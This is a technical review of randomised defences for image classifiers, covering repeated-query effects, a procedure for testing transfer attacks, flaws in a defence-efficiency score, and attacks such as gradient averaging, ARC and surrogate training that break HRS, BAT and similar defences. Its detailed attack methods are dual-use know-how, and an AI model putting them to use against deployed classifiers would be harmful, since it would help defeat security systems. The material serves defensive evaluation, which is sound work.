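In *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) argue that randomness can make a classifier less secure. They call the problem the "Nag Factor", after research on children who repeat a request until a parent gives in. If a random classifier labels an image correctly with probability c, it does so n times in a row with probability cⁿ. If the operator instead draws the randomness once and keeps it, the chance of a correct label on the first try is still c, but every later try gives the same answer, so the chance of n correct labels is also c. Since cⁿ is never larger than c, the fixed version does at least as well on average, though it can do worse on a particular image if the one draw is bad.

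Lucas and colleagues tested repeated queries against randomised smoothing, a defence that adds random noise to several copies of an image and takes a majority vote over their labels. They classified 100,000 noisy copies of each CIFAR-10 test image and grouped the answers into votes of different sizes. Accuracy fell as the number of tries grew, even with the 100 copies per vote that the defence's designers had used. It stayed constant in a fixed version that used the same noise for every query. The test used ordinary images with no computed perturbation, so repeated queries alone were enough to produce errors.

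They also ran white-box PGD attacks on random and fixed versions of three defences. For randomised smoothing, the two versions were equally robust once each vote used about five copies. For a defence that cleans images with an energy-based model (a network that scores how natural an image looks), the two versions were almost equally robust. DiffPure kept 88% accuracy with fresh noise for each query, 83% when it alternated between two noise patterns and 67% with a single pattern. With three patterns, it matched the random version. The absolute figures for DiffPure are probably too high, since Du and colleagues later used exact gradients to reduce its accuracy to 45.7% on a single draw.

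Lucas and colleagues conclude that most of the robustness of these defences comes from their deterministic parts. This does not extend to switching defences under white-box attack, because fixing the path in HRS leaves one ordinary network, which an attacker with its weights could easily fool.

Against a transfer attack prepared in advance, switching does no better on average than a secret choice drawn once and kept. The same is true of Sardino's renewed weights. Switching can lower the attack's average success only by interfering with the attacker's preparations, for instance by returning inconsistent labels to someone training a surrogate. If the attacker already has a good surrogate, switching doesn't make the first try less likely to succeed, and each new draw gives the attacker another chance. Switching can also disrupt query-based attacks, as Lucas and colleagues acknowledge.

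### The test procedure

A tester can measure transfer in six steps:

1. State what the attacker knows and may do. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, advise assuming that the attacker knows how the defence works. A fresh random draw can remain secret, but its distribution should not. The statement should also give the number of training queries, the number of times the attacker may submit a finished image, and how long each path stays in use.
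2. Choose the surrogates. Use the same mix as for a fixed classifier, including a model as similar to the defended one as possible, as Carlini and colleagues recommend. For a randomised network, the tester should also train an independent copy of the complete defence.
3. Fix the perturbation budget before looking at any results. Budgets of 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 16/255 for ImageNet make comparison with published work easier, and a few smaller and larger ones show how success changes with the budget.
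4. Query each unaltered image about 100 times and keep those that the model classifies correctly and stably, for example on at least 99 queries.
5. Compute the perturbations, save the images as files and submit each one about 100 times, with a new draw for every query.
6. Report the distribution of error rates per image, followed by the four measures with 95% intervals.

*Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) notes that testers often compute perturbations on an undefended network and then try them on a version that transforms its input first. The defended version can appear robust only because its weaknesses differ from the original's.

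The selection in step 4 removes images that the model may misclassify even without an attack, but it can also hide a weakness, because an attacker who can choose the image would prefer an unstable one. The report should therefore state how many images the tester removed and how often the model misclassified them.

In step 5, the tester must collect new answers after the attack has finished, because an attack that stops at the first wrong label has often succeeded only through a favourable random draw. Du and colleagues reran an earlier attack, DiffAttack, on a purification defence and queried its saved images again. Robust accuracy was 55.5% with one new draw and 61.6% with 50 draws combined, compared with 46.9% in the original paper. Repeated queries take little time once the images exist. For an energy-based defence, checking a saved image took 27 seconds, whereas a standard evaluation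 took 13 minutes.

If 22 of 100 queries on one image produce errors, the 95% interval for that image's error rate is about 15% to 31%, which is narrow enough to distinguish an image that sometimes fails from one that always does. The precision of the average over the test set depends more on the number of images. With 1,000 images, 100 queries per image and an average success rate of 22.2%, treating all 100,000 queries as independent gives an interval of ±0.3 percentage points. If the errors are concentrated in images that always fail, the correct interval is ±2.6 points, because repeated queries on one image add no information about the others. The tester can get a suitable interval by repeatedly resampling whole images, each with all its answers, and recalculating the average.

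The same answers can also provide an estimate of success in n tries. If k of an image's m queries returned a wrong label, the chance that n of those queries, picked at random, include at least one error is

$$\hat S_n = 1 - \binom{m-k}{n} \Big/ \binom{m}{n}$$

With five errors in 100 queries and n = 10, this is 42%.

Carlini and colleagues also recommend finding the most successful attack for each image instead of only comparing the attacks' averages. On a random model, the tester should choose the best attack with one set of queries and measure its success with another, because luck inflates the highest score in the first set. For example, if ten attacks each have a 20% chance of success on an image and the tester queries the model 20 times with each attack's result, the best of the ten will typically appear to succeed about 34% of the time.

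### Three controls

The controls help to separate the effect of randomness from other reasons why an attack might fail.

The first is the same network with its randomness turned off. For dropout or added noise, this means the base network, and for HRS it means one fixed path. The tester should try several paths, since one may be unusually weak. Carlini and colleagues advise checking that white-box attacks succeed in this setting before gradually turning the randomness back on. If an attack fails even against a fixed, undefended path, the attack code probably has a fault. Lucas and colleagues also recommend that anyone proposing a random defence test a deterministic version.

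The second control is an ordinary network with the same architecture and training data but new starting weights and no run-time randomness. It shows how much protection comes from the hidden model simply having different weights from the surrogate. For HRS, this is a more informative comparison for transfer than a fixed path, because the attack's success rate averaged over fixed paths must match its success rate against the switching network. If a perturbation fools the retrained copy 30% of the time and the switching network 29%, switching has added almost no protection.

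*RANDOM MASK* (2020) describes a similar comparison for networks that drop a random set of values. The paper tests FGSM perturbations computed on one trained network against two others, one with the same structure but different starting weights and one with a different random mask. The two networks performed similarly, which suggests that changing the mask provided little protection beyond retraining.

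The third control measures how often unaltered images change label by chance. *Keep It Real* (2025) reports that this variation makes success rates for purification defences hard to compare with those for other defences. The variation also differs greatly between datasets. In *Are Spiking Neural Networks Harder to Steal?*, Moshruba and Parsa (2026) queried each test image 25 times on networks with randomly encoded inputs. The networks returned an image's most common label on 99.7% of queries for MNIST but only 80.9% for CIFAR-10.

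Chance errors matter most when the attacker can retry. If a classifier mislabels every unaltered image on 5% of queries, ten tries produce at least one error 40% of the time. Selecting stable images only reduces this problem. An image that the model labelled correctly on all of 100 queries could still have an error rate of up to about 3%, which would give a 26% chance of an error in ten tries. The tester should therefore query the selected images again without perturbations and report how often they produce an error beside the attack's success rate, using the same number of tries for both. Adding random noise of the same budget to the unaltered images also shows whether the computed direction of the perturbation matters.

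### The defence efficiency score

A defence that stops more attacks often loses more clean accuracy. *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching* combines the two in a single number, the defence efficiency score:

$$\text{DES} = \frac{\Delta d}{\Delta t + 0.2}$$

Here Δd is the gain in the defence rate (the share of attacks that fail) and Δt is the loss of clean accuracy, both in percentage points. The added 0.2 is meant to allow for small random differences between training runs, which can make a defended network look slightly more accurate than the original.

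At 8/255 on CIFAR-10, HRS stopped 48.9% of PGD attacks and lost 0.48 points of accuracy. If the unprotected network stops none, the score is 48.9/0.68, or about 72. Adversarial training stopped 56.6% and lost 7.11 points, for a score of 56.6/7.31, or about 7.7. HRS scores about nine times as high, although it stopped fewer attacks. The paper's averages over several versions of each defence are closer, at 35.4 for HRS and 7.4 for adversarial training.

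Most of the gap comes from the tiny accuracy loss in the denominator, which is also the least certain number. The paper lists a deviation of 0.23 points for the accuracy of the largest HRS network. Changing the loss by that amount in either direction has a large effect on the HRS score:

| Accuracy loss of HRS | Score |
|---|---|
| 0.71 points | 54 |
| 0.48 points | 72 |
| 0.25 points | 109 |
| 0 points | 245 |

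The same change moves the score for adversarial training only between 7.5 and 8.0. HRS would score 489 if it were 0.1 points more accurate than the original network, and its score would be negative if it were more than 0.2 points more accurate.

CIFAR-10 has 10,000 test images. If two networks differ in correctness on 10% of them, the standard error of the difference in accuracy is about 0.3 points, so a measured loss of 0.48 points would be compatible with no loss.

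The score favours weak defences that lose almost no accuracy. One that stops only 2% of attacks and loses no accuracy scores 10, higher than adversarial training. The score also doesn't account for retries. If PGD had the same 51.1% chance of success against HRS on every image, at least one of ten tries would succeed 99.9% of the time, and the HRS score would fall from 72 to about 0.1. Resubmitting the same image to a fixed, adversarially trained network would give the same result. The true effect on HRS depends on how its errors are distributed, which can't be determined from the published averages. It is clearer to report clean and robust accuracy separately, each with an interval, and to compare defences with similar accuracy loss.

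### Signs of a faulty test

Several patterns suggest that an attack failed because of how the tester ran it. Most come from the checklist by Carlini and colleagues:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Transfer attacks succeed more often than white-box attacks | The white-box attack follows misleading gradients |
| White-box attacks fail even with the randomness off | The attack code or its settings are wrong |
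| One-step white-box attacks beat iterated ones | The step size is too large, or the gradients are unreliable |
| Success does not rise with the budget | The attack does not use the extra budget properly |
| Accuracy stays above chance with an unlimited budget | The attack is not working |
| Doubling the number of steps raises success | The attack needs more steps |
| Success drops when the tester queries the saved images again | The attack stopped after a lucky draw |

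The comparison between white-box and transfer attacks should also cover individual images. A white-box attack can have the higher average success rate and still fail on images where a transfer attack succeeds, and those images may help show what is wrong with the white-box attack. The check on one-step attacks applies only to white-box tests, because FGSM can transfer better than an iterated attack even when the test is sound.

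Approximate gradients are a common cause of overestimated robustness. BaRT's designers reported that their defence, which applies many random transformations to an image, had 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) found that their test had relied on an ineffective approximation of the gradients through those transformations. Du and colleagues observed a similar effect with the energy-based defence, which kept 49.8% accuracy under an attack with approximate gradients but only 6.1% under one with exact gradients. Both attacks averaged over 20 random draws per step, so averaging did not make up for the poor gradients.

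Attacks that estimate gradients from the model's answers normally help to expose such problems. Carlini and colleagues warn that the versions available in 2019 did badly against randomised models, because the answers change even when the image does not. The failure of these attacks is therefore weak evidence that a switching network is robust. A tester can run them with the randomness turned off, when their estimates are reliable, and then submit the resulting images to the switching network.

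## Attacks that take the randomness into account, and the limits they reveal

An attacker with white-box access to a randomised network can average the gradients of many random paths, and an attacker without that access can try something similar with surrogate models. Averaging broke several early random defences, but it can miss perturbations that fool some of the paths, so a network that resists it may still be easy to attack.

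### Gradient averaging

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, attack random classifiers with gradient averaging, also known as expectation over transformation (EOT). Each PGD step follows the mean gradient over k random paths, a₁ to a_k:

$$\bar g = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \nabla_x L(f_{a_j}, x, y)$$

This works because the gradient of the expected loss equals the expected gradient, so the average approaches it as k grows.

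The number of draws matters because PGD uses only the sign of each gradient component. Suppose one pixel's gradient is normally distributed across draws, with a mean of 0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.05. A single draw has the correct sign 58% of the time, an average of ten draws 74% of the time, and an average of 100 draws 98% of the time.

Athalye and colleagues broke stochastic activation pruning (SAP) using ten random draws. Dhillon and colleagues had tested it only with a one-step attack. Athalye and colleagues also had to fix a numerical fault, because SAP divides by survival probabilities that can be close to zero. Their attack reduced SAP's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9% with a budget of 0.015 and to 0% with 0.031, or about 8/255. Accuracy at the larger budget was below 10% even when they counted an attack as successful only if the network misclassified the image all ten times.

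Athalye and colleagues also broke a defence that randomly resizes an ImageNet photograph from 299 pixels a side to between 299 and 330, then pads it with zeros to 331. Size and position can combine in 12,528 patterns. The defence's designers measured 32.8% accuracy against an attack on a small, fixed set of patterns, and dismissed an attack on many more as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues drew new patterns at each step, so they didn't need to try every one. Their attack reduced accuracy to 0% with a budget of 0.031, and every image received the label they had chosen. The designers' attack had overfitted to its fixed patterns, much as attacks on a fixed ghost network do.

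In both defences, the random variants stay close to one base network, so the average gradient is useful for attacking all of them. These results are therefore weaker evidence about separately trained branches.

Plain averaging is also incomplete when the image affects the choice of path, as in LeapNet. If path a has probability π(a | x) and loss L_a, the gradient of the expected loss has two parts:

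$$\nabla_x \sum_a \pi(a \mid x) L_a(x) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid x) \nabla_x L_a(x) + \sum_a L_a(x) \nabla_x \pi(a \mid x)$$

Averaging over sampled paths estimates only the first sum and leaves out the effect of making high-loss paths more likely. Suppose one path has a loss of 0.5 and a probability of 0.9, while another has a loss of 2.5 and a probability of 0.1. The expected loss is 0.7. A perturbation that makes the two paths equally likely raises it to 1.5 without changing the loss on either path.

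*Dynamics-aware Adversarial Attack of Adaptive Neural Networks* (Tao, Duan and colleagues, 2024) addresses a similar problem in networks that skip layers depending on the image, without any randomness. The attack replaces each yes-or-no choice with a smooth function, so the gradient includes the effect of switching a layer on or off. The same approach should work on LeapNet's decision network.

### Averaging without the hidden paths

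An outsider can't compute the hidden paths' gradients, but can train several networks and average theirs. How well this works depends on how closely the outsider's networks resemble the hidden ones. Suppose the gradients all have the same length, and any two networks, whether surrogates or hidden paths, have gradients with cosine c. The average over K surrogates then has the following cosine with the gradient of any hidden path:

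$$\cos\varphi = \frac{c\sqrt{K}}{\sqrt{1+(K-1)c}}$$

With c = 0.3, it cannot exceed √c, or 0.55, however many surrogates the attacker adds, and 20 surrogates already bring it to 0.52. The formula does not include the number of hidden paths, so adding more of the same kind does not help the defender against this attacker. The defender can instead lower c by making the hidden paths less like anything an outsider would train.

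*Stochastic Substitute Training* includes a small test of such an attack. The hidden model was an MNIST classifier that set a random half of the pixels to zero for every query. The attacker trained four convolutional networks on the MNIST training set, averaged their predicted probabilities and perturbed each image to push the average towards a chosen label. With perturbations of average length 3.52, 84% of images fooled the hidden model on more than 50 of 100 queries, but only 30% fooled it on more than 90. With an average length of 6.31, these shares rose to 93% and 81%.

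The perturbations were large. A perturbation of length 3.52, spread evenly over the image, would change each pixel by about 32 grey levels, and one of length 6.31 would change each pixel by about 57.

### Surrogates trained on random answers

An outsider who can query the hidden model can train a surrogate on its changing answers. If the model returns scores, the surrogate can learn their average even when the attacker queries each image only once. For a random score Z and a surrogate's prediction s, the expected squared error is

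$$\mathbb{E}\left[(Z-s)^2\right] = \mathrm{Var}(Z) + \left(\mathbb{E}[Z]-s\right)^2$$

The surrogate can't change the variance, so the best it can do is predict the mean. Errors on individual images tend to cancel out over a large training set.

The main attack in *Stochastic Substitute Training* uses this loss. Its surrogate learned from the hidden model's scores for 70,000 images, made by adding seven levels of random noise to the MNIST test images. The surrogate was slightly more accurate on ordinary digits than the randomised model it imitated (97.9% against 96.6%). When each pixel could change by at most 0.25, 94 of 100 perturbed images fooled the hidden model on more than 50 of 100 queries, and 75 fooled it on more than 90. For the Papernot attack, which uses only labels, the corresponding counts were 47 and 20.

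The attacker also tests intermediate perturbations on the hidden model, so this is not a pure transfer attack. An attack can take 900 steps, so testing each step on 100 random draws could require 90,000 queries for one image. The attacker also needs the model's logits, which a deployed classifier may not reveal.

Moshruba and Parsa studied attackers who see only labels. They attacked spiking neural networks, which in their experiments receive an image as ten rounds of random pulses, with more pulses for brighter pixels. For comparison, they also attacked ordinary networks with the same convolutional layout. Each attacker could send 102,400 queries and trained an ordinary network as a surrogate.

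On MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing, copying worked about as well against the spiking networks as against the ordinary ones. The surrogates agreed with the spiking networks on 74% to 91% of test images and with the ordinary networks on 73% to 98%. Targeted attacks, however, transferred much less often to the spiking networks. With the most effective method, the success rate on MNIST was 15.4% against the spiking network and 50.3% against the ordinary one. On Fashion-MNIST, the rates were 21.5% and 53.7%. On CIFAR-10, copying failed against both kinds of network, with agreement below 40%, so those results provide little evidence about transfer.

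Most of this protection may come from noisy training labels. Moshruba and Parsa repeated the Papernot attack on MNIST, but sent each image five times and kept the most common label:

| Hidden model and attacker | Agreement on test images | Untargeted transfer | Targeted transfer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network, one query per image | 96.1% | 52.7% | 11.4% |
| Spiking network, one query per image | 90.3% | 24.5% | 1.9% |
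| Spiking network, vote of five queries | 90.2% | 63.6% | 12.0% |

Voting restored transfer without improving agreement on ordinary digits, which is another reason not to judge a surrogate by its fidelity. The spiking network labels real digits consistently nearly all the time, but it is much less consistent on the attacker's artificial images. If an image has two possible labels and a single query returns the more common one 70% of the time, a majority vote over five queries returns it 84% of the time. The total number of queries did not increase, so querying each image five times left the attacker with only a fifth as many different images. The perturbation budget was large, at 64/255, and the voting test covered only MNIST and one attack.

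*Output Randomization* (Park, Khan and colleagues, 2021) instead adds normally distributed noise to the classifier's outputs. Used at run time, this is very effective against attacks that estimate gradients from small differences between answers. ZOO, for example, divides the difference between two answers by 2h, with h set to 0.0001. If the loss changed one for one with the output, noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would give each estimate a standard error of about 71. Averaging 10,000 pairs of answers would still leave an error of about 0.7. On ImageNet, ZOO's success rate fell from 69% to zero at the highest noise level. A finished transfer attack does not estimate gradients from these answers, so the noise can stop it only by changing the final label.

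For their transfer test, Park and colleagues instead added strong noise to the outputs during training and none at run time. The attacker had the hidden model's architecture and training data. Perturbations transferred very well from a surrogate trained without noise, but much less from one trained with noise like the hidden model's. White-box results on a CIFAR-10 network suggest that misleading gradients are the reason. The network kept 88.1% accuracy under PGD with the usual cross-entropy loss, but 0% under PGD with the CW loss. A surrogate that copies such a defence exactly can have the same misleading gradients, so a tester also needs surrogates trained without the defence.

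Neither study randomises the network's structure. The spiking networks randomise only the input, and the network in Park and colleagues' transfer test was not random when it answered. It is still reasonable to expect voting to help against a switching network that draws a new path for every query. But if the network uses the same path for every query, the surrogate learns about only that path.

### When the average gradient misleads

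An attack can raise the average loss without causing any errors. For example, a defence might pick between two linear classifiers with equal probability. Each has a margin of 0.8 on an image and a gradient of length 1, and the two gradients are 120 degrees apart. The attacker can move the image by a Euclidean distance of 1.

Moving against the average of the two gradients lowers each margin by cos 60°, or 0.5. Moving against the first gradient alone lowers the first margin by 1 but raises the second by 0.5. With the logistic loss, ln(1 + e^(−margin)), the results are:

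| Perturbation | First margin | Second margin | Average loss | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.37 | 100% |
| Against the average gradient | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.55 | 100% |
| Against the first gradient | −0.2 | 1.3 | 0.52 | 50% |

The average loss is highest at a perturbation that fools neither classifier, so a tester who relied on averaging would report 100% accuracy on this image. The true accuracy is 50%, because an allowed perturbation can easily fool either classifier alone, but none fools both. More steps or random restarts would not help, since the attack has already found the highest average loss.

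Dbouk and Shanbhag (2022) prove that, for linear classifiers, following the average gradient of a randomised ensemble is equivalent to attacking an auxiliary classifier whose weights mix those of the real ones. The system never answers queries with this auxiliary classifier, so fooling it may not fool any of the real ones.

In the example, averaging the gradients fails whenever they are more than about 74 degrees apart. Testing with an averaging attack can therefore make defences that train their networks to have dissimilar gradients seem more robust than they are.

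### The ARC attack

Dbouk and Shanbhag designed an attack called Attacking Randomized ensembles of Classifiers (ARC) to avoid this problem. It counts how many of the possible classifiers each perturbation fools, weighted by the probability that the system will pick them. The attacker must know all the classifiers and their probabilities, but not which one will answer. At each step, ARC works as follows:

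1. Order the classifiers from most to least likely.
2. Approximate the next classifier by a linear one around the current image, and find the nearest decision boundary and the direction towards it.
3. Add a move in that direction to the changes already made in this step, and rescale the total to the step size. When the boundary is within reach, choose the weight of the new move so that it should fool this classifier despite the earlier changes.
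4. Clip the result to the perturbation budget and calculate the ensemble's average accuracy on it.
5. Keep the new perturbation if accuracy has not risen. Otherwise, return to the previous one and continue with the next classifier.

In the two-classifier example, ARC first moves against the first gradient and reduces accuracy to 50%. It then tries a perturbation that fools the second classifier but no longer the first, so accuracy stays at 50%, which is the correct answer.

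Dbouk and Shanbhag prove that, for linear classifiers, ARC lowers the ensemble's accuracy on an image that all its members classify correctly if any allowed perturbation can. ARC doesn't always find the best perturbation, however. If the gradients in the example are 70 degrees apart, moving against their average lowers both margins by 0.82 and fools both classifiers, while ARC's single pass for linear classifiers fools only one. A tester should therefore run both attacks and keep the better result for each image.

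The main experiments test boosted adversarial training (BAT), a defence by Pinot and colleagues. BAT first trains one network adversarially, then trains a second on perturbed images computed from the first. At run time, it picks the first network about 90% of the time. The table shows accuracy with a budget of 8/255, or 4/255 on ImageNet:

| Network and dataset | First network alone, PGD | Random pair, averaged gradients | Random pair, ARC |
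|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 45.7% | 61.1% | 40.7% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 51.7% | 61.6% | 47.4% |
| WideResNet-28-4, CIFAR-10 | 51.9% | 63.9% | 48.7% |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 22.3% | 33.4% | 17.5% |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 24.3% | 35.9% | 19.5% |

The random pair looks 10 to 15 percentage points more robust than its first network alone when the attack uses averaged gradients, but it is 3 to 5 points less robust under ARC. With only two networks, the attacker can compute the average gradient exactly, so there is no random sampling error.

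A simple calculation would also have exposed the problem. An attacker who ignores the second ResNet-20 reduces the first one's accuracy to 45.7%. Even if the second network classified every perturbed image correctly, the pair's accuracy would be 0.9 × 45.7% + 0.1 × 100%, or about 51%, so the measured 61.1% overstates the pair's robust accuracy. Adding ten random restarts to the averaged attack raised measured accuracy to 63.0%, although restarts should only make an attack stronger.

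ARC also did much better than averaged gradients against three networks trained with DVERGE, which trains each network to resist perturbations that exploit the others' weaknesses. Each network classified about 87% of images correctly when the perturbations were computed on one of the other two, but none when they were computed on itself. If the defence chose each network with equal probability, an attack on one network would leave about 58% accuracy. At a perturbation size of 8/255, averaged gradients left 43.4% accuracy and ARC left 14.9%. On average, one ARC perturbation caused more than 2.5 of the three networks to misclassify the image, despite the low transfer between individual networks.

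### The most that randomisation can gain

Suppose a defence chooses among M equally likely paths and the attacker knows all of them. If each path has some allowed perturbation that fools it, attacking any one path causes an error at least 1/M of the time. Accuracy on that image can't exceed

$$1 - \frac{1}{M}$$

The limit is 50% for two paths, 80% for five, 96.7% for 30 and 99.9% for 900. This seriously restricts a pair of networks but barely restricts the largest version of hierarchical random switching (HRS).

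For a large network, weaknesses that the paths share matter much more. PGD succeeded about half the time against HRS at 8/255, the rate expected if each perturbation worked on about 460 of the 900 paths. These figures also assume a single submission, and repeated tries would raise the attacker's chance of success.

An attacker without the network's weights may succeed at a rate below 1/M, because it may be impossible to find a perturbation that fools even one hidden path without knowing that path's weights. But if the hidden paths share a weakness with the attacker's surrogate models, the success rate can be far higher than 1/M.

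In *Randomization Matters* (2020), Pinot and colleagues argued that for any fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers is more robust. According to Dbouk and Shanbhag, the result applies to attackers who use a deterministic strategy. It shows that a better mixture exists, but a particular pair of trained networks may not be one.

Dbouk and Shanbhag (2023), in *On the Robustness of Randomized Ensembles to Adversarial Perturbations*, give the exact condition for two classifiers. Let η₁ and η₂ be the shares of images on which an attacker can make each classifier wrong. Let P be the share on which the attacker can fool either classifier, but never both with one perturbation. Randomising beats the better classifier only if

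$$P > |\eta_1 - \eta_2|$$

When this holds, the best choice is to pick each classifier half the time, and the error rate under the strongest attack is

$$\eta = \frac{\eta_1 + \eta_2 - P}{2}$$

Otherwise the defender should always use the better classifier. If each classifier fails on 50% of images and P is 20%, randomising reduces the error rate to 40%. If the second classifier fails on 80% of images instead, randomising helps only when P exceeds 30%, so with P at 20% it makes the system worse.

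BAT falls far short of this condition. An attacker can fool its second network on essentially every image, so η₂ is about 100%. The first ResNet-20 has an error rate of 54.3%, so P would have to exceed 45.7%. This would require that no single perturbation could fool both networks on more than 84% of the images where the first can be fooled. The theorem also means that BAT's 90:10 split cannot be the only best choice, because either an equal split or one classifier alone is always at least as good.

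The condition applies to any two classifiers and any bounded set of perturbations, but P is hard to measure. A weak attack can miss joint perturbations that exist, which makes P look larger than it is. Dbouk and Shanbhag also expect transfer to keep P small in practice. They propose BARRE, a training method for randomised ensembles, and report that it makes them about as robust as adversarially trained networks and ensembles that run all their members. They claim its main advantage is that it needs less computation.

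Training can also reduce the benefit of randomness. Developers usually want every path to give the same answer, because disagreement lowers clean accuracy. *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (Gao, Shumailov and colleagues, 2022) argues that training for this agreement makes random input transformations less effective. As the model's output comes to depend less on the random draw, the model behaves more like a fixed one, and an attacker can treat it as one. The argument probably extends to random paths. HRS trains each upper branch to work with every lower branch, and Random Normalization Aggregation trains one path on perturbations computed on another. Such training can make every path more robust, but that gain would remain if the defender fixed the path.

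### Networks with several exits

Multi-exit networks can return a prediction from any of several depths, usually to save computation on easy images. A defender can choose a set of exits at random and average their predictions if there is more than one. Four exits give 15 possible sets, and five give 31.

In *Rethinking the Adversarial Robustness of Multi-Exit Neural Networks in an Attack-Defense Game*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that earlier tests often attacked the wrong exits. Those tests usually attacked one fixed exit, averaged the loss over all exits, or picked the single-exit attack that did the most damage overall. Xu and colleagues first estimate accuracy for every combination of attacked and answering exits. Their evaluation, AIMER, then attacks the set of exits that should work best against the defender's known probabilities.

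The largest correction was for a non-random network, an adversarially trained ResNet-18 that always answered from its third exit. It kept 55.9% accuracy under AutoAttack in the strongest earlier test, but only 42.4% under AIMER. The difference was much smaller for a VGG-16 that chose between its third and fifth exits with equal probability. On photographs of house numbers, its accuracy was 39.2% in the strongest earlier test with 100-step PGD and 37.7% under AIMER.

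They also propose a defence, NEED, which uses game theory to choose the exit probabilities. Suppose attacking exit A leaves 40% accuracy there and 50% at exit B, while attacking B leaves 52% at A and 38% at B. A defender who always uses A can guarantee only 40%, but picking each exit half the time guarantees 45% against these two attacks. If a third attack on both exits leaves 41% at each, the guarantee falls to 41%, only one point better than always using A. The calculated benefit of randomising therefore depends on whether the calculation includes the strongest attacks on both exits.

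Xu and colleagues combined NEED with four kinds of adversarial training on a VGG-16 for CIFAR-10. Accuracy rose by only 0.4 to 1.5 percentage points under 100-step PGD, and by 3.0 to 5.7 points under AutoAttack. The PGD test is more dependable here because AutoAttack can work poorly on random networks, as the results for Random Normalization Aggregation suggested. Without adversarial training, NEED's random exits raised accuracy under AutoAttack only from 0% to 0.3%, probably because the exits share so many layers. All these tests were white-box, so they don't show how well an outsider's attack would transfer.

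### Whether ARC would break HRS

Dbouk and Shanbhag's main experiments used ensembles of two or three complete networks, and no published test seems to have run ARC on HRS. The HRS designers' own adaptive tests used averaged gradients and fixed paths, so ARC's effect on HRS can only be inferred.

HRS can reasonably be expected to have lower accuracy under attack than the published tests showed. Its gradients point in widely different directions, which is when averaging them is most likely to mislead an attack. A better search could also exploit the weaknesses that the paths share. But ARC's large advantage over averaging comes from tests on small ensembles, most of them BAT pairs with one very weak member. HRS has many similar paths, so ARC's advantage could be smaller there.

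A full ARC attack on HRS would also take a lot of computation. At each step it would visit all 900 paths and check each new perturbation on every path, a total of 810,000 checks. The paths share 30 sets of convolutional layers, so a tester could reuse their outputs, but the checks would still take 27,000 passes through those layers. Using only 30 paths, one through each lower branch, would reduce this to 900 passes per step, but the tester would then have to try the finished perturbations on the other 870 paths.

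An outsider could run ARC on a set of surrogates and submit the result to HRS. ARC is designed to fool as many surrogates as possible, regardless of the margin, so its perturbation might fool each one too narrowly to transfer well. Averaging the surrogates' logits may therefore remain the better transfer attack, even where ARC is the better white-box test.

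## Choosing and combining defences

Switching paths at run time protects no better, on average, than a secret, fixed path against a perturbation made in advance. A randomised design is therefore worth its drawbacks only if it improves on fixed defences, several of which are designed specifically to stop transfer attacks.

### Operating costs of the randomised designs

| Design | Storage, compared with one network | Training | Time per image |
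|---|---|---|---|
| Pool of 50 networks | 50× | 50 runs | Unchanged |
| Block Switching, five branches | Up to 5× | Five runs and a short joint run | Unchanged |
| HRS, 30×30 | 30× | 60 runs | Unchanged |
| Random Normalization Aggregation | Slightly over 1× | Adversarial training | Roughly unchanged |
| LeapNet on a ResNet-18 | 1.02× | 2.2 times as long as ordinary training | 36% shorter |

Thirty copies of a 42.7-megabyte ResNet-18 would take about 1.3 gigabytes. A server can hold that, but a small device may not be able to, and loading a branch from disk for each query would slow each answer. Switching also makes batch processing less efficient. If 64 images take independent random paths through the 30×30 network, they use about 27 of the 30 lower branches, so the server has to run many tiny batches instead of one large one.

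LeapNet is fast and also takes little time to train. Ma and colleagues trained it in 818 seconds, including 366 for the ordinary ResNet-18 it starts from. Adversarial training took 1,154 seconds with one-step FGSM perturbations and would have taken longer with PGD.

Randomised networks can also give different answers for the same image. If a classifier labels a photograph correctly on 90% of queries, two queries will disagree at least 18% of the time. Someone who appeals against a decision may get a new answer from the same picture, and an auditor can't reproduce the old one without knowing which path produced it. The operator should log the path or random seed with each decision, along with the version of the weights. For the 30×30 network, the path is two numbers between 1 and 30. An auditor can rerun that path to reproduce the decision, then query many others to check whether an unlucky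 choice of path caused it.

An operator could instead compute the path from a secret key and the image file, so that the same file always gets the same answer. This would simplify audits and make it pointless to resubmit an identical file. However, an attacker could still trigger a new draw of the path by changing one pixel by one level.

### Adversarial training

An adversarially trained network gives consistent answers and needs no extra storage. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024, revised 2026) tested such networks on 5,000 ImageNet images with a budget of 4/255. The table shows attack success rates when the surrogates had ordinary training. In addition to adversarial training, the Swin-L, a large transformer, had extensive pretraining and data augmentation.

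| Attack | Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | Adversarially trained Swin-L |
|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM (transfer) | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Ghost networks (transfer) | 1.7% | 0.5% |
| LGV (transfer) | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| TREMBA (surrogates and queries) | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Square (queries only) | 16.1% | 8.7% |
| AutoAttack (white-box) | 43.8% | 26.0% |

TREMBA and LGV, which collects many versions of a surrogate during extra training, each fooled an undefended ResNet-50 on nearly 90% of images. Adversarial training stopped almost all of these attacks but was less effective against Square, which needs no surrogate.

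However, the transfer figures are too favourable to the defender. When Djilani and colleagues used adversarially trained surrogates, the attack success rate against robust models rose by about 6.4 percentage points on average. The rate for Ghost networks rose from 0.5% to 8.2% against the Swin-L, and the rate for BASES, which uses queries to adjust the weights of several surrogates, rose from 1.3% to 12.6%.

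Against an undefended ResNet-50, robust surrogates did 35 points worse than ordinary ones on average. Awad and colleagues had found the opposite, but their surrogates had only mild adversarial training and their attack budget was four times as large. A tester who doesn't know how the hidden model was trained needs both kinds of surrogate.

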